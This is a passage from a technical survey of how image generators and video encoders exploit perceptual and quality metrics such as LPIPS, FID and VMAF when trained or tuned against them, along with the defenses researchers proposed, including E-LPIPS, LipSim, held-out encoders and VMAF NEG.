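| Pixel distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Pixel distance is a useful baseline because it has no hidden features to exploit, so its reversals must come from comparisons that were nearly tied to begin with. Under the gradient attack, LPIPS does much worse than pixel distance. DISTS also uses classifier features but does about as well as pixel distance, so those features don't by themselves make a distance as fragile as LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible. Their percentages matter directly for uses such as detecting copied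 images, but they don't measure how often a generator trained on LPIPS will go wrong.

### Reconstructing one image without a generator

In *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe artifacts that appeared during actual training. They wanted a generator that produces in one step the image that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces in fifty. They stored Stable Diffusion's finished images for millions of starting noises and trained the generator to reproduce each one from the same noise.

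Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. LPIPS needs pixels, and converting latents to pixels and computing the loss took 117 milliseconds and 15 GB of extra memory per training iteration. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a VGG classifier directly on latents and calibrated it with the same human judgments as LPIPS. The result, LatentLPIPS, agreed with people about as well as the original, with 74.29% against 73.36% on ordinary distortions and 63.21% against 63.23% on the output of real programs. But generators trained with it produced wavy, patchy artifacts.

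To find out why, the researchers reduced the problem to a single image. They encoded a 512-pixel picture as a latent $x$, started from a random latent $\hat x$, and used the gradient of the loss to adjust its 16,384 numbers:

$$\hat x^{*}=\arg\min_{\hat x}\; d(\hat x,x)$$

With plain LatentLPIPS, the search didn't converge. Only part of the picture came out correctly, and the rest had the same waves and patches. The researchers then applied a random transformation, such as a flip, shift, rotation, change of size or color, or erased patch, to both latents at every step before measuring the distance. With these transformations, the search reproduced the picture almost perfectly, and it converged faster and better as they added more kinds. Ordinary LPIPS, computed on pixels, reproduced the picture roughly.

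This test separates the loss from the generator. A generator in training can fail because it is too small, has seen too little data, or has to compromise between millions of examples. The single-image test has no generator weights. The search can set every number in the latent freely, and the perfect answer, $x$ itself, is available at a distance of zero. Failure can then come only from the loss or from how the optimizer follows it, and adding the transformations changed only the loss.

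When the search got stuck, LatentLPIPS still correctly measured the wavy picture as far from the target, but following its gradient didn't bring the picture any closer. The picture therefore wasn't an adversarial solution in the sense of Kettunen and colleagues' first attack. Kang and colleagues write of "blind spots" but suspect a badly shaped loss surface, and the high loss fits a badly shaped surface better. Fort and Whitaker's earlier experiments with CLIP also suggested that some failures come from the path the search takes.

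Random transformations, which had also helped with CLIP, can help with both problems. A latent that is stuck under one transformation is probably not stuck under the next. They also remove flat directions. If each transformation $T$ is linear and $H_T$ is the curvature at the transformed reference, the averaged distance near the reference is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[(Tv)^{\top}H_T\,(Tv)\big]$$

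No term in this average can be negative, so a change $v$ goes unnoticed only if nearly every transformed view misses it.

The transformations also improved the full generator. After 20,000 training steps, its FID was 67.17 with plain LatentLPIPS and 22.95 with the transformations, compared with 25.94 for ordinary LPIPS and 110.55 for squared error on the latents. Training on LPIPS can make FID misleadingly good, since both use classifier features, but this is less likely to explain a gap between two versions of the same loss. Calibration against human judgments had not revealed the problem with plain LatentLPIPS.

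### What the defenses cost

The transformations came from Kettunen and colleagues, who had applied the idea to ordinary LPIPS. Their version, E-LPIPS, applies the same random combination of shifts, flips, color changes and size reductions to both images, and averages over many combinations. It also compares all the convolutional layers and the raw pixels, replaces a pooling operation that hides many activations from later layers, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations.

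Kettunen and colleagues repeated the first attack as they added these changes. The distance an attacker could move the picture, in multiples of the noisy copy's distance, fell from 16.3 to 14.5 with the extra layers and new pooling, then to 10.8 with shifts, flips and rotations, 6.3 with color changes, 4.6 with resizing, and 3.0 with dropout. The attack used gradients averaged over the transformations, a technique that had already broken similar defenses for classifiers. The researchers think a distance metric is harder to attack than a classifier because the attacker has to control features throughout the network instead of only its final output.

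E-LPIPS matches human judgments 69.16% of the time, compared with 68.65% for LPIPS with VGG, on which it is based. One random combination per training step is usually enough, and adds about 20% to the time needed to compute the loss and its gradient. E-LPIPS gave slightly but consistently better results than plain LPIPS in training networks to remove noise and enlarge images. With certain network designs, training with plain LPIPS sometimes got stuck on strange outputs, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

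*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) used adversarial training, repeating the calibration on human judgments while an attacker altered one of the two distorted patches by up to 8/255 per pixel value. This changes the channel weights but leaves the classifier as it was, so R-LPIPS can rely less on fragile features but can't learn better ones. Averaged over the six groups of test patches, agreement with people fell from 69.8% to 69.2% without an attack. Under attack, it rose from 59.9% to 62.4%, recovering only about a quarter of the agreement lost to the attack.

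Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues went further in *LipSim* (2023) with a metric that has a provable limit. Their feature network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input does, and its outputs always have length 1. The distance is $d(x,x_0)=1-\langle f(x),f(x_0)\rangle$, so for any change $\delta$

$$|d(x+\delta,x_0)-d(x,x_0)|=|\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),\,f(x_0)\rangle|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

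This guarantee reduces agreement with people much more. On NIGHT, a collection of human similarity judgments about whole images, LipSim matched people 85.58% of the time, while DreamSim, the leading metric at the time, matched them 96.16% of the time. Under an attack of Euclidean size 2, LipSim still matched people 72.20% of the time, while DreamSim fell to 0.93%.

With the same settings, the proven guarantee covers a smaller share of judgments, 62.88%, against changes of size 36/255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of that size alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Training for a wider safety margin raised the guaranteed share to 66.39% but lowered ordinary agreement to 82.89%.

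| Defense | Agreement with people, undefended → defended | Effect of an attack, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| E-LPIPS | 68.65% → 69.16% | Picture moves 16.2 → 3.0 times the noise distance |
| R-LPIPS | 69.8% → 69.2% | Agreement falls to 59.9% → 62.4% |
| LipSim (compared with DreamSim) | 96.16% → 85.58% | Agreement falls to 0.93% → 72.20% |

The rows use different data and attacks and cover different errors, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. LipSim's bound keeps small changes from causing large distances, but it doesn't keep visibly different pictures from measuring as close. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the bound. R-LPIPS's attacker could push a patch in either direction, but only by small amounts. Of the three, only E-LPIPS has been tested against the large, visible changes that matter most for a generator.

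LipSim's loss of agreement with human judgments may not be inevitable either. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) built a perceptual metric from an adversarially trained CLIP. Without tuning on human judgments, it outperformed existing metrics, and with tuning it matched the best of them while remaining robust. Unlike LipSim, it has no provable guarantee of robustness.

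### Why these losses work in everyday training

Developers still use plain LPIPS despite these weaknesses. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026) describes training an image tokenizer, an autoencoder that turns pictures into discrete codes and back. The tokenizer's loss combines the absolute pixel difference (weight 1.0), LPIPS (0.1) and a discriminator loss (0.5).

The reference image already removes much of the danger that the generator will exploit the loss. A classifier or CLIP can keep rewarding more exaggerated features, but a distance can't fall below zero, and the correct picture reaches zero. *QualiTeacher* (2026) instead restores damaged photographs using scores from networks that rate an image without a reference, and a few of its results had grid-like artifacts. An earlier method that also used the rating network MUSIQ produced them far more often. Shorter training only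 reduced the artifacts, but replacing MUSIQ with another rating network eliminated them. The researchers suspect that MUSIQ had learned to associate sharp, repetitive textures with good photographs.

A reference doesn't remove the flat directions around it, which is why the pixel loss matters. Adding squared pixel error with weight $\lambda$ changes the approximation near the reference to

$$\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_2^2$$

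so every change now has a cost, including changes that LPIPS misses. The balance between the terms matters. In *PISE* (2026), which reconstructs images from very limited measurements, a VGG-based loss caused oscillating artifacts when its weight exceeded 0.1, with the pixel loss at 1. Below 0.01, the usual blur returned.

A discriminator is a network trained alongside the generator to tell generated images from real ones. Because it keeps learning, it can pick up on any regular artifact that the generator adopts, which a frozen network can't do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much the two additions contribute in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They trained a super-resolution network with DISTS-style distances built on different classifiers. The table gives the average of four learned quality scores. Real high-resolution images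 scored 64.36, and training on pixel loss alone gave 51.98.

| Features used in the loss | Perceptual loss only | With pixel loss | With discriminator | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.37 | 58.83 | 61.80 | 62.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.37 | 56.73 | 62.12 | 62.53 |
| CLIP | 42.04 | 52.86 | 61.99 | 60.79 |
| VGG-16 with random weights | 57.99 | 57.91 | 55.71 | 57.86 |

The perceptual loss alone tended to produce checkerboard patterns. The discriminator removed most of them and raised the scores for every trained network. The researchers conclude that the pixel loss adds little, which is true for VGG-16, but CLIP gained almost 11 points from it. The experiment also understates the role of pixel loss, because every run began with a network that had already trained on pixel loss alone for 100,000 steps, and the pixel term's weight afterwards was only a hundredth of the perceptual term's.

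VGG-16 with random weights predicted human judgments of quality worse than any of the other distances, but it was a better training loss than ResNet-50 or CLIP when there was no discriminator. Agreement with people again poorly predicted how a distance behaves under optimization. However, the scores in the table come from networks, and people might rank the pictures differently.

Image compression offers stronger evidence from people. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh et al., 2026) describes PICO, an image compressor that Apple designed to run on phones. In a large study with human raters, established formats such as AV1 needed 2.3 to 3 times as many bits as PICO for the same quality. PICO trains first on squared pixel error alone, then adds a discriminator, LPIPS and a multi-scale version of SSIM. The researchers found that the discriminator invented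 details and artifacts without suitable pixel and perceptual losses, and that with several losses together it could no longer "exploit specific weaknesses within a single loss".

PICO still needed two corrections. Even tiny invented details can make small lettering unreadable, so a text detector marks the lettering, and training in those areas relies more on pixel differences and less on the discriminator. Color also needed correcting, because PICO compresses a picture in square tiles and neighboring tiles came out in slightly different shades. The perceptual losses and the discriminator largely ignore gradual changes across an image, so an extra pixel loss at several resolutions reduces the mismatch.

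*Chroma Clues* (2026) found a related weakness in LPIPS. Noise added to an image's brightness raised the LPIPS distance much more than noise added to its color, in all three standard color systems tested. Some of this imbalance is appropriate, because people also see fine detail better in brightness than in color. But it means that training on LPIPS penalizes generators less for color errors, and the paper uses color statistics to tell synthetic images from real photographs.

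## Fréchet Inception Distance as a training target

LPIPS needs a reference image, so it can't evaluate a generator that creates new images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Researchers have ranked image generators by FID for nearly a decade, and many designs succeeded because of their low FID, even though nobody trained them on it directly.

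Both sets pass through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Just before its category scores, the network describes each image with 2,048 numbers, called features. FID takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), which usually has 50,000 images, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

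where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs, and 5.5 and 1 in generated ones. The distance is $0.5^2+1^2=1.25$, and most of it comes from the generator's lack of variety. Suppose instead that the feature is 3 in half of the generated images and 7 in the other half. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, as in the real photographs, so the distance is zero even if the real values form a bell curve around 5.

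FID can miss a difference because the mean and covariance don't reflect it, or because the features don't capture it. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) studies the features, which are only one linear step away from the category scores. Inception can therefore discard anything that doesn't help classify ImageNet photographs.

### Lowering FID by selecting images

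Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first mapped which parts of a picture influence FID. They added one generated image to a set of 49,999 and used gradients to find the areas that affected FID most. In portraits, these areas were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so Inception labels portraits by other objects in them, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. In pictures of cats, which do have ImageNet categories, the influential areas were more often on the animal.

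The researchers then tried to lower FID without improving any pictures. They left the generator, StyleGAN2, unchanged and only selected among its outputs. In the first test, they counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each category. They drew generated images and discarded any whose category had already reached its real-image count. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

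The second test optimized FID directly. The researchers generated 250,000 candidates, gave each a weight $w_i$, and computed the generated mean as

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $f_i$ holds the features of image $i$. They weighted the covariance in the same way, adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images with the weights as probabilities. To see whether the pictures had really improved, they recomputed the distance with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and from CLIP.

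| Dataset, as reported by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues | FID | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 → 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 → 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 → 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 → 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 → 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −5% |

Selecting generated images by weight cut FID by 60% without an obvious visible difference, although a new generator that achieved the same reduction would count as a breakthrough and should produce visibly better images. Among the face images, the tenth with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest contained visible artifacts about equally often, so the selection wasn't simply removing bad pictures. Matching just the few most probable categories of each image produced most of the drop in FID, while the CLIP distance stayed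 almost constant.

As with best-of-N selection, every selected image was an ordinary output of the generator, here StyleGAN2, so no adversarial pattern was involved. The score still improved enormously while the images stayed about the same.

### Training losses that share features with FID

Something similar can happen by accident when a training loss relies on a network trained on ImageNet. Projected FastGAN trains its generator against a discriminator that receives features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier. On portraits, it reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people in an earlier study had found its faces worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two generators with similar FID and diversity. Projected FastGAN's faces had more distortions, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly better CLIP-based distance.

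Their explanation is that the discriminator leaks information about ImageNet categories, so the generator learns to reproduce whatever looks like those categories in the training photographs. They recommend confirming any FID gain from ImageNet pretraining with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet, but they don't advise against the pretraining itself. They still consider FID dependable for monitoring a single training run, and generally for comparing small changes to one design.

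Training with LPIPS creates the same overlap, since LPIPS also compares features from an ImageNet classifier, and can make FID misleadingly low. Consistency models, which learn to turn noise into an image in one step, are trained to produce consistent outputs at neighboring noise levels. Earlier versions measured the mismatch with LPIPS, but *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models* (Song and Dhariwal, 2023) stopped using it. *Enhancing Low Dose Computed Tomography Images Using Consistency Training Techniques* (2024) gives the reason as "undesirable bias in evaluation".

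The replacement, called the pseudo-Huber loss, compares pixels directly:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\lVert x-y\rVert_2^2+c^2}-c,\qquad c=0.00054\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of color photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels, $c$ is about 0.03. The loss behaves like squared error when the difference is much smaller than $c$ and like plain distance when it is much larger, so a few large errors don't dominate training. Song and Dhariwal found that it made the training updates less variable than squared error did and gave notably better samples. *Poisson Flow Consistency Training* (2025) lists the resulting FID on CIFAR-10 as 2.51 in one step and 2.24 in two, better than methods that distill a diffusion model.

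Consistency models therefore don't need LPIPS to reach a low FID. It is harder to say how much LPIPS had inflated the earlier scores. Even with Song and Dhariwal's other improvements, LPIPS still had a significant advantage over the traditional pixel losses, but we can't tell from FID whether that advantage came from better pictures or from the features that LPIPS and FID share.

### Training on the distance itself

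Every step in computing FID is differentiable, so a generator can also train on it directly. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, made the calculation faster. The slow part is the matrix square root, because $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$ has 2,048 rows and columns. But a batch of $m$ images contains only $m$ feature vectors. If $C_g$ holds these vectors, centered and scaled so that $C_gC_g^\top=\Sigma_g$, and $C_r$ does the same for real images, then

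$$\mathrm{Tr}\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i\big(C_g^\top C_r\,C_r^\top C_g\big)}$$

The matrix on the right is only $m \times m$, and its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$. Standard software then backpropagates the gradient through Inception to the pixels.

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the covariance of 2,048 features, and faster arithmetic doesn't solve this sampling problem. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried batches of 1,024 images on pMF-B, a one-step image generator, and its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

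Their solution, FD-loss, estimates the statistics from many batches but sends the gradient through only one. After each batch, it updates a running mean $\mu$ and a running average $M$ of the products $ff^\top$:

$$\mu\leftarrow\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M\leftarrow\beta M+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad \Sigma_g=M-\mu\mu^\top$$

Training treats the older values as constants. With $\beta=0.999$, the same generator's FID fell to 0.81, and larger generators reached 0.72. ImageNet's validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs. By this measure, the generated pictures are closer to the training set than other real photographs.

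Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of image grids from the same category and collected 2,929 votes on which looked more realistic. Participants preferred real photographs to the best generator tested, despite its FID of 0.77. They also preferred the trained generators to the original ones in all three families tested, so the training did improve the images. But their training used three encoders (Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE), so the study doesn't show whether training on Inception alone would have improved realism as much.

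The available evidence on that question comes from other encoders. Yang and colleagues divide each generator's Fréchet distance by the distance for real validation photographs, so a score of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as those photographs are. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without labels, while SigLIP2 and CLIP learned from images with text. The rows show pMF-B after training on different encoders, and no run trained on CLIP.

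| Trained on, as reported by Yang and colleagues | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average of six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

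Training on Inception reduced FID, the Fréchet distance in Inception's features, by 76%, but reduced the same distance in CLIP's features by only 10%. Some of the improvement was real, since the distance fell with every encoder, but most of it was specific to Inception. Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP2 raised FID, but Yang and colleagues judged the objects in the resulting pictures better formed than those in the pictures with the lowest FID.

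The result was worse for JiT, a generator that normally needs many denoising steps. When the smallest version was trained on Inception to generate images in a single step, its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its average over the six encoders worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. With all three encoders in the target, the average fell to 5.53. Inception alone seems to be enough for improving images that are already decent, but not for training a generator to make them in a new way.

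### Training on Inception taken to extremes

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou et al., 2026) isolated an adversarial solution by freezing pMF-B and learning one noise pattern to add to all of its images. The noise is plainly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

The same divergence can appear during ordinary training. In one JiT run on Inception alone, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues produced a more extreme case by raising the learning rate a hundredfold and deliberately optimizing Inception-based scores. The generator reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs. But its average over six encoders was 50.66, and the pictures had artifacts and unnatural colors.

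Training on FID discourages a generator from repeating its best picture, which is an advantage over rewards that score images one at a time. Repetition shrinks the covariance of the generator's features, which worsens the FID. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used FID as the reward in score-only reinforcement learning in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*. They kept a large set of generated images, replaced 1% of it with new images of the same categories, and rewarded the new images with the negative FID of the updated set. The FID of their generator, SiT, fell from 8.30 to 5.77. When SiT was trained instead on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, its images lost their variety and showed strange rainbow patterns, and its FID rose to 34.26.

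This run shows little sign of hacking. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, which were not in the reward, fell by 28%, almost as much as the 30% drop in FID. The starting point may explain part of the difference from the Inception runs above. SiT's FID was 8.30 at the start and 5.77 when training stopped, far from the range below 1 where the encoders' results differ most.

Other methods try to give each image its own reward. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a leave-one-out version of FID, and *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) scores an image by how much FID would change if similar images made up a slightly larger share of the output. The second reward depends on the generator's other current outputs, so the reward for a kind of image can fall once that kind becomes common.

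### Adding encoders that keep learning

Gao and colleagues argue that any fixed set of encoders leaves permanent blind spots, so they add an encoder that trains alongside the generator. Much like a GAN discriminator, this encoder learns to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it.

An encoder could increase the distance without capturing any new difference between the images by multiplying all its features by a constant $a > 1$, which multiplies the distance by $a^2$. Whitening prevents this by transforming the features so that those of real images always have a mean of zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix. Without whitening, FID rose to 10.69 and the generated images degraded badly.

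The next table compares four runs on the smallest JiT. Each run uses Inception, MAE and either SigLIP2 or its predecessor SigLIP as the fixed encoders. The held-out encoders are ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The averages for the fixed encoders are calculated from the two averages that Gao and colleagues report, one over all six encoders and one over the three held-out encoders.

| Extra encoder | FID | Average of fixed encoders | Average of held-out encoders |
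|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| None, trained for longer | 1.71 | 6.8 | 8.63 |
| Inception, frozen | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| Inception, still learning | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |

The learning encoder helped, lowering the held-out average by 29%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to its ability to adapt, because a frozen copy of the same network made results worse. That is persuasive as a comparison of methods. But in the two bad runs, distances rose far more on the fixed encoders than on the held-out ones, so training had failed to optimize its own target and the runs aren't examples of hacking. The noise pattern and the diverging Inception and CLIP distances are better evidence that frozen features are a misleading training target.

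More encoders and better features don't fix FID's other weakness, its reliance on the mean and covariance. In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the features of real images with a mixture of up to 16 bell curves, each with its own mean and covariance. Such a mixture could distinguish the output of the generator that produces only 3s and 7s from a smooth spread around 5. On the largest JiT, their method reduced the average distance over the same held-out encoders from 4.44 with FD-loss to 2.57, but FID rose from 0.75 to 0.94. Since both FID values are well below the 1.68 of real photographs, the increase probably means little.

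FD-loss and the mixture method were also used to train the text-to-image generator FLUX.2 [klein] to work in one step instead of four. PickScore, which was not part of the training target, was 21.85 for the original, 21.62 after FD-loss and 21.98 after the mixture method. The mixture method also raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, from 0.794 to 0.900. But the reference images for training included GenEval images, so some of the gain may come from this overlap, which changing the encoder would not fix.

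### Replacing Inception with DINOv2

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic metrics with people's ability to tell generated images from real ones. It found that FID underrates the realism of diffusion models relative to human judgment, and proposed computing the distance from DINOv2 features instead. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the DINOv2 version agrees better with human judgment.

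The human error rate, the share of judgments that people get wrong, is higher when the generated images are more realistic. For nine older generators of CIFAR-10 images, it generally rose as the DINOv2 distance fell, from 9% at the largest distance (1,301) to 39% at the two smallest (327 and 306). NVAE was the only clear exception. Its distance (921) was smaller than those of two other generators (1,089 and 1,208), but people recognized its images as generated more easily.

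None of those nine generators had trained on DINOv2, so the agreement, like LPIPS's agreement with people on ordinary distortions, may not hold once generators are optimized against it. Generators now train on DINOv2 features too. *PixelDiT* (2025) describes one that learns to align its internal features with DINOv2's. After 80 passes through the data, its FID was 2.36 with the alignment and 6.58 without it. FID uses a different network, so this gain isn't a direct product of shared features, but a DINOv2 distance for the same generator would be open to the objection that Song and Dhariwal raised about LPIPS and FID.

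Yang and colleagues' runs give a rough measure of how much a better encoder helps. Training on DINOv2 reduced the DINOv2 distance by 79% and the CLIP distance by 32%, while training on Inception reduced the Inception distance by 76% and the CLIP distance by 10%. A larger share of DINOv2's improvement carried over to an encoder outside the target, but well over half of it still didn't. Adding MAE to the target also made the earlier paradox appear in the MAE results. After training on the three encoders, the largest pMF scored 5.77 with CLIP but 0.35 with MAE, which would make its pictures much closer to the training set than real photographs are.

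Held-out encoders also vary in how independent they are of the encoder used for training. The ConvNeXt in these tests, like Inception, had been fine-tuned on ImageNet categories, and the same generator scored 0.57 with it despite never training on it. Including ConvNeXt in an average therefore makes training on Inception look more general than it is.

Researchers can also make a held-out encoder less reliable for evaluation without computing its gradient. Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026), which trains the part of a generator that turns latents into pixels, all reserve ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP for evaluation. If the field keeps choosing its methods by these encoders, it will favor methods whose flaws they miss, as it did with Inception. Yang and colleagues ran their human study partly to check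 that they hadn't just found a broader metric that generators could still exploit.

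## VMAF and PESQ, quality metrics from streaming and telephony

Streaming services and telephone companies also use automatic scores in place of human ratings. VMAF predicts how viewers would rate a compressed video, and PESQ predicts how listeners would rate speech after it has passed through a phone line. Both compare the processed recording with the original, as LPIPS does for images. Developers have optimized against both in much the same way as they have against neural perception models, although neither metric is a neural network.

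### What VMAF measures

Netflix built VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) to judge the picture quality of professionally made films and series after compression and resizing. Engineers use it to compare codecs, the programs that compress video, and to decide how to encode each title. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a de facto standard for the video industry.

The original version of VMAF computes a few features of each frame and combines them with a regression fitted to viewers' ratings. It normally clips the result to between 0 and 100. One feature measures how much neighboring frames differ, and the others estimate how much detail from the source video has survived.

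Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains why these detail features respond to contrast. The first, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats each small area of the processed frame $D$ as the original $C$ multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise $V$:

$$D = gC + V,\qquad g=\frac{\sigma_{CD}}{\sigma_C^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{CD}$ is the covariance of the two versions and $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance of the original. VIF then divides the information a viewer could get from the processed frame by the information in the original:

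$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i\log_2\!\Big(1+\dfrac{g_i^2c_i^2}{\sigma_{V_i}^2+\sigma_N^2}\Big)}{\sum_i\log_2\!\Big(1+\dfrac{c_i^2}{\sigma_N^2}\Big)}$$

where $c_i^2$ is the original's variance in area $i$ and $\sigma_N^2$ stands for noise in the viewer's own visual system. A perfect copy has a gain of 1 and a VIF of 1. Compression blurs away detail, so its gain is below 1. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 gives a gain of 1.5 with no added noise, so VIF rises above 1.

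The second feature, the detail loss metric, normally counts no more detail than the original had. But when horizontal and vertical detail have grown in the same proportion, which indicates a contrast change, it counts all the extra detail.

The bonus has a purpose, since moderate sharpening or added contrast can please viewers. But Netflix designed VMAF for compressed and resized video, where the metric's features normally stay at or below 1. Li acknowledges that VMAF overestimates the quality of over-enhanced video.

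### Raising the score with contrast and sharpening

Zvezdakova and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, looked for this weakness with two standard filters. Unsharp masking exaggerates edges, and histogram equalization widens the range of brightness values. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find filter settings that raised VMAF without lowering SSIM much, and compressed the filtered clips as usual. On a time-lapse of a bay, histogram equalization raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening worked on three of the four clips. The researchers collected no viewer ratings, but they show frames that look almost the same before and after filtering.

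In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues tried more filters on 618 videos. The most effective one, which equalizes small areas of the frame separately, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. An untouched video already scores close to 100 against itself, so these scores must not have been clipped at 100. A codec developer using the normal, clipped version would gain less.

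They also asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos. In direct comparisons, people preferred the original 58.3% of the time, although VMAF was on average 46% higher for the processed versions. Viewers ranked one tone-mapping filter, which redistributes brightness, above the original, and ranked a combination of gamma correction (a brightness curve) and unsharp masking last. Yet the average VMAF gains of these two were nearly the same, at 37.0 and 34.6.

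Encoder developers had a practical reason to use such filters. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites results for libaom, a video encoder that its developers tuned for VMAF. Tuning with preprocessing reduced the bits needed for the same VMAF by 37.91%, compared with 4.69% when the tuning affected only compression decisions.

### The "no enhancement gain" version

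Li's solution, called VMAF NEG for "no enhancement gain", puts a ceiling on the gain in each area:

$$g_i \leftarrow \min(g_i,\,1)$$

A similar limit stops the detail loss metric from counting more detail than the original contained. Li tested both versions on a frame from a standard test video, with clipping turned off.

| Frame, as reported by Li | Ordinary VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
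| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The cap reverses the order of the two compressed frames. On two collections of rated videos with ordinary compression, it lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points, and the scores' correlation with viewers' ratings stayed about the same.

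Siniukov and colleagues then attacked VMAF NEG, the capped version. Applying gamma correction and unsharp masking together before compression raised VMAF NEG scores by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%. The gain exceeded 5% on 15 of 22 videos.

The formula suggests how this is possible. Suppose compression reduces the gain in some area to 0.8. If a filter first increases the contrast there by 20% and compression removes the same proportion as before, the gain becomes 0.96, which raises the score but stays below the cap. NEG therefore removes the reward for exceeding the original's contrast, but an encoder can still raise its score by boosting contrast before compression reduces it. Viewers might welcome some of that compensation. Siniukov and colleagues didn't ask viewers about the videos tuned for NEG, though the same pair of filters had come last in the earlier comparison.

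The cap also keeps the score from rising for changes that viewers like, such as the tone mapping. Netflix therefore recommended NEG for comparing codecs and ordinary VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. In June 2026 it released VMAF v1, which has the cap on by default "to preserve creative intent", according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement. If the aim is to deliver a film as its makers finished it, extra contrast is an error even when viewers like it.

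### How speech enhancement came to train on PESQ

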